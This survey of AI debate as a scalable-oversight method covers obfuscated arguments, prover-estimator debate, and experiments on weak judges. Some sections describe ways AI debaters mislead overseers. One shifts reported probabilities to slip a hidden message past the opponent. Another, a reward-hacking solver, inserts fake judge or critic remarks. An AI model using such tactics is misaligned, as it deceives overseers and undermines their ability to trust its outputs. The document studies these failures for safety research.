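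Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step then has a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors were independent, the whole argument would have a 37% chance of being right (0.999^1000), but here it has no chance because one step is wrong. To expose the flaw, the honest debater must guess which half of the argument contains it about ten times in a row. This succeeds in roughly one debate in a thousand. In the other 999, the judge correctly approves a sound step, and the dishonest debater wins.

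The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent suspects a flaw but can't name it, because a dishonest opponent can claim the same about an honest argument. Random checks separate the two cases slowly. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is equally likely to contain one mistake or none. If the judge checks 500 steps at random and finds no mistake, the chance that there is one falls only from 50% to 33%.

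Arguments that fail only if many steps fail are much easier to test. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 pieces of evidence and is false only if at least 200 of them are. If the conclusion is false, ten random checks would find a false piece of evidence at least 89% of the time, compared with 1% for the argument with a single flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because it is short or because it fails only if it has many of them. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of this kind.

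A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw will be. The debater picks a subclaim that supports the answer and is probably true if the answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. When the answer is wrong, the flaw is in the argument for the subclaim if the subclaim is false, and in the step from the subclaim to the answer if it is true. Neither debater knows which, and each further split spreads the doubt over more steps.

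Honest arguments in the physics debates also became long. Barnes and Christiano show two debates that each had about 30 points with less than half of the argument tree written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a final claim. A judge who is wrong 5% of the time has little basis for such confidence.

Obfuscated arguments resemble the horizon effect in that the problem lies outside the part of the tree that anyone examines. In chess, a search that goes deep enough will find the loss, because it lies further along the same line. In an obfuscated argument, the debaters can reach the bottom of the tree and get a correct judgment there, but still miss the flaw because it is on a different branch.

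### Two ways of exposing a false argument

One solution is for Alice to write out the whole argument in advance, so that Bob can look for the mistake directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. However, an AI may know the answer through shortcuts that people can't judge, and the same argument may be too long to write out in steps that they can.

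*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to keep the recursion but test whether Alice can answer the subquestions. In the prime factor example, Bob could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob already knows the answer, so a copy that always says no would reveal that Alice can't answer such questions. But Bob has to create similar problems together with their solutions, and for some puzzles that is as hard as solving them. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say it doesn't know.

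### Prover-estimator debate

A third approach does not require Bob to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, revising a 2025 paper) describes a protocol in which Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, and Bob only estimates how likely they are to be true. Alice then has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong.

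1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates how likely it is to be right. The more likely Bob thinks it is, the larger Alice's starting reward, which is small in any case.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely the subclaims are to be true or false together.
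4. The system randomly draws a set of true and false subclaims according to Bob's estimates, and works out whether the current claim would hold. On average, this shows whether Bob's new estimates agree with the old one. Alice gains points if they disagree in the direction Alice predicted and loses points if they disagree in the other. Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to examine, and the process returns to step 2 with more points at stake.
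6. At the lowest level, a human judge decides whether the last subclaim is true, and this decision replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice presents the argument with one flaw in 1,000 steps, all at once. Bob can reply that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right but that exactly one is wrong, so the conclusion is false. If Alice bets that a particular step is more than 99.9% likely to be right, she gains 0.001 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. On average, she gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

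### Stability

Bob could now defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The protocol prevents this only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors depend on one another.

If a true claim has 20 parts that must all hold, ρ is 20, because the errors might never overlap. Now suppose the claim is that most of nine studies find a drug effective, and six do. The claim fails only if at least two of those six are flawed, so ρ is 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is about 4 when two thirds of a large body of studies support the drug.

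In the example of the nine studies, with one round of splitting before the human judge decides, the protocol uses ρ to set the stakes at up to 1/9 of a point for the starting reward, 1/3 for the first round and 1 for the last. If Bob honestly gives Alice's claim a probability of 100%, Alice earns 0.11 points. If Bob says 40%, Alice's starting reward falls to 0.04. To stay consistent, Bob must then claim a 60% chance that two of the six good studies are flawed, which lowers his estimate that each one is sound to 80%. Alice picks one, the judge finds it sound, and Alice gains 0.20 points. Her total is 0.24 points instead of 0.11, so Bob loses points by lying.

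With the same stakes and 20 parts that must all hold, Bob could support the 40% by lowering the estimate for each part only to 97%. Alice would gain 0.03 points from the judge and end up with 0.07, less than the 0.11 she would get against an honest Bob, so Bob would benefit from lying about a true claim. Setting the stakes for ρ = 20 would remove this advantage but also cut the starting reward to 1/400 of a point.

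This matters for training because small differences in reward take many debates to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. Training with ordinary recursive debate needs about q^d if Bob has to pick among q subclaims at random. For five levels of arguments like the one about nine studies, these formulas give 243 and 59,049 debates, respectively.

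### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove guarantees for both honest and dishonest provers:

- An honest prover who can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of splitting the question earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator who limits the prover's average to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. This estimator needs only a limited amount of computation beyond the prover's.

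The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover can't benefit from an unstable argument. An honest prover who has only unstable arguments also loses, even if both debaters know the answer is right. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to guard against accepting wrong ones.

Both guarantees concern average scores, so they give debaters a reason to answer correctly but don't ensure a correct verdict in any single debate. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by constructing one, repeatedly correcting its estimates against the true answers. Nobody has those answers in practice, and the proof doesn't provide another way to train the estimator, so training might not find one. The limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 134 million for q = 9 subclaims.

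The main theorem in the 2025 version mistakenly defined stability in terms of each subclaim's probability given the others. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who found and fixed the mistake joined as authors.

### Objections and later work

In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the original version, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that the difficulty had always been telling them apart from long honest arguments, and that a protocol that rejects both does not solve it. She also noted that the stability condition excluded proofs in which every step must be correct. The corrected definition allows these proofs, but with ρ equal to the number of parts, so the protocol has no advantage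 in training over picking parts at random.

How serious this problem is depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving used a majority-vote construction like von Neumann's to argue that true answers have stable arguments when there is enough independent evidence. But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent, and they left open whether a human judge could tell with even three pieces. Barnes conceded that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

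Other commenters asked about biased judges and unequal debaters. Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people consistently rated pleasant claims as likely and unpleasant ones as unlikely. Alice, who writes the subclaims, could word them to exploit this bias. Irving called such biases a big issue and gave people's optimism about new safety schemes as an example. Another reader asked about flaws that Alice can find but Bob can't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two similar models, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were much stronger than Bob.

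In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented a new protocol with guarantees for the worst case instead of the average case. It also returned to the stronger standard of earlier work on debate, in which a debater's best strategy does not depend on what the other does.

The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small language models and reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were mostly irrelevant to the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training. But the models were weak, the debates were short, and the experiment did not test obfuscated arguments,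 so the result is stronger evidence about the difficulty of training than about the theorem.

### Debates that end too early

A debate can also go wrong by stopping before the judge has heard enough. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled this with debaters who take turns revealing facts. The debaters know every fact and have no reason to lie about any of them, because the judge could check and penalise them. The judge draws the right conclusions from what they reveal, but will hear only N facts from each.

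They proved that such a debate favours the truth if the answer depends on at most N facts, since an honest debater can reveal them all without the other's help. A debate that is one round shorter can fail to favour the truth. Suppose the judge must decide whether an odd number of the town's ten pipes are damaged, and thinks each pipe is as likely to be damaged as not. After nine rounds, an honest debater has described nine pipes while the opponent has stalled with irrelevant facts. The judge still gives each answer a probability of 50%, and only a tenth round would settle the question.

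In the same model, a longer debate can temporarily mislead the judge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a water sample has failed a test. If it has failed, the water is unsafe only if the code on the bottle matches the code in the surveyor's log, which is true half the time. The judge therefore starts out 90% confident that the water is safe. In fact, the sample has failed but the codes don't match, so the water is safe.

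In the first round, one debater reveals the failed test. The other, who is honest, can reveal only one of the two codes, which is meaningless without the second. The judge's confidence falls to 50%, which is worse than with no debate. In the second round, the honest debater reveals the second code, and the judge's confidence rises to 100%. This is not depth pathology, because the first round reduces the judge's error from 18 percentage points to 10 on average over all the possible facts. But an overseer who stopped after one round couldn't tell whether that round had made the judgment worse in this case.

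### Correct verdicts with a hidden purpose

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debate can reach the right verdict and still serve another purpose. In their example, an AI debating whether a bridge is unsafe could prove that it is while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. Nobody has asked about the cause, and the opponent has no reason to dispute it.

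They study this mathematically in the version of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2024 protocol that handles computations involving chance. At each step, Alice reports the probability of the next result, and Bob objects if the report is too far from Bob's own estimate. Bob has to allow some difference because both estimates come from random samples. Alice can exploit this allowance by shifting every report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message.

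In a computation that is not very sensitive to individual steps, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points barely affect Alice's chance of winning. But the information the debate reveals about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until a substantial part of the message is revealed. With shifts this small, reaching that point could take millions of steps. Longer debates therefore give Alice more opportunity to pursue the hidden purpose, even though the verdicts remain just as accurate. The result covers only what the debate reveals, so it doesn't show that a judge would notice or believe the message.

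Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object to the average shift over many rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a consistent shift does not, so averaging over 256 rounds can expose shifts 16 times smaller than checking a single round can. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of debates about true claims, while an Alice whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1%. The judge has more work, however, because it may have to check every round in the average. The rule also applies only to the reported numbers, so it would not stop an AI that reports them accurately and conveys its message through its choice of true evidence, as in the bridge example.

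## Experiments with longer debates and longer reasoning

The proofs about debate mostly assume a judge who makes no errors. Experiments with language models show how fallible judges perform when given more argument or more time to think. When accuracy falls, the earlier cases suggest three possible causes. Independent errors may accumulate over more steps. The participants may share a mistake, so going over the question again doesn't correct it. Or someone may have picked arguments for their effect on the judge, which favours arguments whose mistakes the judge overlooks.

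Researchers use the word "debate" for two arrangements. In a cooperative discussion, several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again, and a vote decides the final answer. In an adversarial debate, the debaters try to persuade a separate judge.

### Discussion among models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested cooperative discussion in groups of three small models, using various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered alone and then revised its answer twice after reading the others' reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions that a majority vote got right before and after the two rounds.

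| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of ten groups and three question sets, though many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two models agreed with it, and some that kept their right answer in the first round abandoned it in the second. Promising the models a payoff for correct answers didn't help.

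A single Llama got 57.0% of the common-sense questions right. A vote among three raised this to 63.0%, but discussion before the vote lowered it to 58.6%. The discussion seems to have turned partly independent errors into shared ones, which a vote cannot correct. But the models saw answers and arguments together, so we can't tell whether they followed the majority or were persuaded by a convincing mistake. No model was trying to win, so the drop probably didn't come from models deliberately choosing persuasive mistakes.

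Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models settle 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, such as whether a share index had passed a certain level. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. All three received the same search results. A majority vote without discussion was right 82.9% of the time, but a vote after one round of discussion was right 76.1%.

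Confident models that talked others out of correct answers can explain very little of the fall, although Kota blames them for it. The models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, which can't account for a difference of about 80 questions. The OpenAI model had a net loss of ten, while DeepSeek gained six and Llama gained two. Much of the gap existed before any discussion. When all three models agreed from the start, they were right 88.3% of the time in the voting experiment and 80.2% in the discussion experiment. The two experiments used different prompts, which may be the reason.

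Kota's study gives better evidence of shared errors. Three models that are each right 82% of the time would reach 91% by majority vote if their errors were independent. The actual vote barely beat the best single model, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Agreement reached only through discussion was also a poor sign of a correct answer. The models were right on 56.9% of the 58 questions where this happened, though these were probably harder than average.

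### Debates before a separate judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters lacked this advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly.

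Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan's judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. The consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate.

In early 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested whether debaters' arguments help a judge who has already seen the proposed answers. GPT-5-nano judged debates by the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B, on programming tasks and visual puzzles. In the main version, two debaters each wrote a solution and then made two speeches, and the judge could accept both solutions, one of them or neither. In nearly every comparison, judges who saw only the solutions did at least as well as judges who also saw the speeches.

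On the programming tasks, GPT-5-nano accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after two consultants each defended their own solution without answering the other, and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdict was correct 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts GPT-5-nano gave without speeches, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

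The extra errors were mainly false acceptances, concentrated on cases where both debaters were wrong. This looks more like a consistent bias in the judge than a build-up of independent errors. The debaters had not trained against this judge, but one variation added mild selection by having them write four versions of each speech and use the highest-scoring one. In the version with one solver and one critic, this raised the GPT-5 judge's accuracy on the visual puzzles from 72.6% to 80.1% under debate, but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% under consultancy. Selecting for persuasion therefore helped on these puzzles when there was an opponent, but on the programming tasks it slightly favoured consultancy.

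### A critic who may agree

A few months later, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reported better results with a different format. One model proposes a solution, and a critic decides whether it is right and argues for that view. After the two exchange rebuttals, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything does badly. Debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. It had no clear effect in the other three, where the judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them.

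The study also tested length directly, by comparing full exchanges with versions that stopped after the openings. These are four of the eight combinations:

| Task and judge | Solution only | Solution and further explanation | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
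| Maths, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |

Rebuttals never changed the score by more than 0.05 in either direction. Further explanation from an unopposed consultant was more harmful, lowering the score by 0.07 to 0.11 for all three pairs of models on the maths problems. The three researchers read the transcripts and found that it made judges agree too readily. They kept the solutions fixed when comparing formats (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026), so these differences come from the added text and not from better or worse solutions.

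Judges seem to have mostly copied the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge that defers to the critic can be at most about as accurate as the critic, and a rebuttal adds little once the critic has taken a side. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may also have made the same errors. A reader suggested pairing models from different families, and the researchers planned to test this.

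Julian Michael, who has also worked on debate experiments, objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent. The researchers agreed that the format is not adversarial. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because judges accept fewer solutions under it. In response, they reported balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Debate still raised it by 5.8 to 14.3 percentage points in the same five combinations.

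### What the added text tells the judge

A vote counts each model's answer once, even without discussion. If a model switches to the majority's view during a cooperative discussion before the vote, the vote loses a dissenting opinion and may gain nothing in return. In a debate, a critic can offer something the judge didn't have, such as a test case on which a program fails. This helps only if the judge can check it, or if the critic is right more often than the judge.

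That may explain why the two studies involving Elasky and Nakasako disagree. In the first, most debaters defended their own solutions whether they were right or wrong, so the judge could learn little from their confidence. In the second, the critic worked out whether the solution was right before taking a side, so its choice was useful evidence in itself. But the second study also used stronger models and different tasks, so the format may not be the only reason.

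Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about little-known scientific developments, with three turns each of up to 100 words. They had about half of the human judges start with a false general belief about the topic. After one debate, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Results varied widely among AI judges without an assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

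The same study tested whether judges became more accurate after discussing the debate among themselves. Human accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after. For the AI panels, the researchers told some judges to hold a true general belief and others a false one, which kept accuracy near 50%. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven judges drawn from different models, which did not have to agree, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

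Conformity probably caused much of the harm. In panels of three identical models that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Mixed panels improved, which suggests that shared errors contributed to the harm in identical panels. However, the mixed panels also included stronger models and gave each judge a different personal background, so the experiment doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement.

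### Selecting for persuasion

Language models can write many arguments and keep the one that a judge likes best. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, separately measured how this affects persuasion and accuracy. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely each solution was to be right. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the most convincing of n solutions.

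On programming questions with no critic, selecting from more solutions made the submitted solution more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic largely removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. This helped more than letting the solver use the same amount of text to think. On visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On formal mathematical proofs, the critic helped but the rebuttal lowered accuracy. The main experiment had only 28 questions across the three subjects. Selecting the best critiques made no measurable difference.

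A small calculation shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and one in twenty is a mistake that the judge finds more convincing than any right solution. The judge recognises all the other mistakes. The most convincing of n solutions is then right with probability

0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no solution is a persuasive mistake. The second is the chance that all of them are ordinary mistakes, which is subtracted. If a critic exposes nine out of ten persuasive mistakes, the formula becomes 0.995ⁿ − 0.495ⁿ.

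| Solutions to choose from | Accuracy without critic | Accuracy with critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 77% | 92% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 78% |

The critic delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

Training a model to win a judge's approval selects for that approval much more strongly than choosing among 50 samples does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions contained them. When the same model also trained as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%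 and held steady. Training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3% accuracy.

This experiment distinguishes between the possible causes better than most. The judge never changed, and averaging eight of its verdicts on each solution would have removed much of any random error. Yet without a critic, its verdicts became less and less accurate. The change must have come from the solver, which was learning what this judge would wrongly accept.

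One of the judge's weaknesses was a bias toward long critiques. In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the debates balanced, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

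### Exact search against an image classifier

A 2026 version of Irving and colleagues' pixel game comes closest to testing game search against a fallible judge. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only four of the 36 squares in a picture. The first player names what the picture shows. In consultancy, that player also chooses all four squares. In debate, an opponent chooses two of them to make the judge doubt the claim. Because there are only 58,905 ways to choose four squares, the players can calculate the judge's response to every one and use exact minimax.

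The first player names the class that will score best with the judge, whether or not it is correct. The researchers varied the players' strength by changing how many of their best options they chose from at random. At the weakest setting, the players choose squares completely at random, and the first player names the class that the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible selections. The table shows how often the first player's claim is correct.

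| Pictures | Weakest players | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters, two turns | Strongest debaters, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Digits without simple statistical cues | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing without simple statistical cues | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Colour photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

On ordinary digits, the judge is right only 60.6% of the time when it sees a single random selection of squares. Averaging over all the selections raises this to 93.5%, so many of its mistakes must differ between selections and cancel out. A strong consultant instead searches for the few selections that mislead the judge most. The judge, the pictures and the number of visible squares stay the same, so the consultant's worse results can only come from which squares it selects. In a debate, the opponent prevents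 most of the damage, but even strong debaters hardly do better than averaging without debate.

This also suggests that much of the improvement Irving and colleagues found in 2018 might have been possible without debaters, because they compared debate with a judge who saw one random set of pixels, not with an average over many sets. This is only an inference, since the two experiments used different classifiers and revealed different amounts of each picture.

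Taking four turns instead of two changed the strongest debaters' results by less than half a percentage point. Both versions revealed four squares, so they differed in the order of play but not in the amount of evidence.

The researchers also trained judges on the debates they would have to judge. With an opponent who only attacks the claim, accuracy on digits was 93.4% with two turns and 88.9% with four. With a consultant, accuracy was 94.4%. However, each player considered 36 pairs of squares per turn in the two-turn version but only six single squares per turn in the four-turn version. The narrower choice could explain the lower score, so the drop isn't good evidence of depth pathology.

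### Longer reasoning by one model

Reasoning before answering can lead a model to a wrong answer even when there is no opponent to mislead it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant mathematical puzzles, and must say how many fruits you have, which is always two.

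With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right. When the researchers asked it to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. With snippets of computer code as the distraction, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the first task and improved with longer reasoning on the second. In their reasoning, the models that failed typically notice the distraction, consider the simple answer, and then return to the distraction because they try to use everything in the question.

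Independent slips don't explain this well, because they should also lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic problems, where Gema and colleagues found no decline. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant facts about the students. A few worked examples largely corrected this, which is more typical of a mistaken approach than of random error.

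Other studies find that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, but the length may not be the cause. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), the pattern probably arises because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same question. On average, the longest attempt was 5.4 to 18.8 percentage points less accurate than a random one, depending on the model. On maths problems, the shortest attempt was 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a random one.

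Longer reasoning can accompany errors without causing them, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more while trying to recover. This distinction matters in Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles, where Claude Opus 4 did better when the researchers asked it to reason for longer. But when it chose its own length and they ranked five of its attempts at each puzzle by length, the longer attempts were less accurate.

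### A best length for a chain of reasoning

Errors accumulate as reasoning gets longer, which is one reason to expect accuracy to peak at some length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) describes theoretical and experimental work by Wu and colleagues (*When More is Less*, 2025) in which accuracy rises and then falls as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Very short chains have to do too much in each step, while very long ones give errors more chances to build up.

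A simplified model, not the one in that paper, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a model splits a problem into N steps, all of which must be right. Each step has a 1% chance of a careless slip, however easy it is. It also has a 1/N² chance of failing because it is too hard, so smaller steps are much safer. The chance that the whole chain is right is then

[0.99 × (1 − 1/N²)]ᴺ

| Steps | Chance that all are right |
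|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 50 | 59% |
| 100 | 36% |

If every step is a quarter as hard for a more capable model, so that the second chance of failure is 1/(4N²), the best length falls from ten steps to five. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) similarly predicts that the best length gets shorter as models become larger and more capable. Chains of overseers involve the same trade-off.

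*Critical Thinking* (2025) found such a peak on ten tasks that require logic or keeping track of changing information. Independent slips could explain the peak, but so could a model that becomes more distracted as it goes on. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether repeated attempts fail at different steps or keep making the same mistake.

It is unclear how far this applies to current models. The newest models Gema and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4 and o3, both from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from late 2026. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (April 2026) still found that longer reasoning could lower accuracy on the hardest math competition questions. Training may remove the problem in some cases. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's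 accuracy initially collapsed with longer reasoning. After the researchers trained the model with rewards for the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers, longer reasoning improved accuracy up to a peak.

### Judges who think before deciding

Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence on how a judge's own reasoning affects its verdicts. They weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The solver then learned to exploit it much faster, and the critic began inventing quotations. With this judge, adding a rebuttal to the debate kept the verdicts more accurate, and the solver's accuracy almost matched what it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, early trials showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

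A longer debate can partly make up for a judge that thinks less. But the experiment compared only two judges, which differed in both their reasoning and the length of their replies, so it can't show whether a judge also has a best length of reasoning, beyond which its verdicts get worse. A judge's reasoning can also change during training even when the judge itself stays the same. In training without a critic, the normal judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, because the solver had found solutions that led the judge to check less.

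More time can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had people check GPT-4's answers by searching online, and the participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people consulted a language model about factual questions. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because they asked more about the questions they found hardest.

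Confidence predicted accuracy better in Carro and colleagues' debates. Human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments were that confident, so an overseer who relied only on those would leave most questions undecided.
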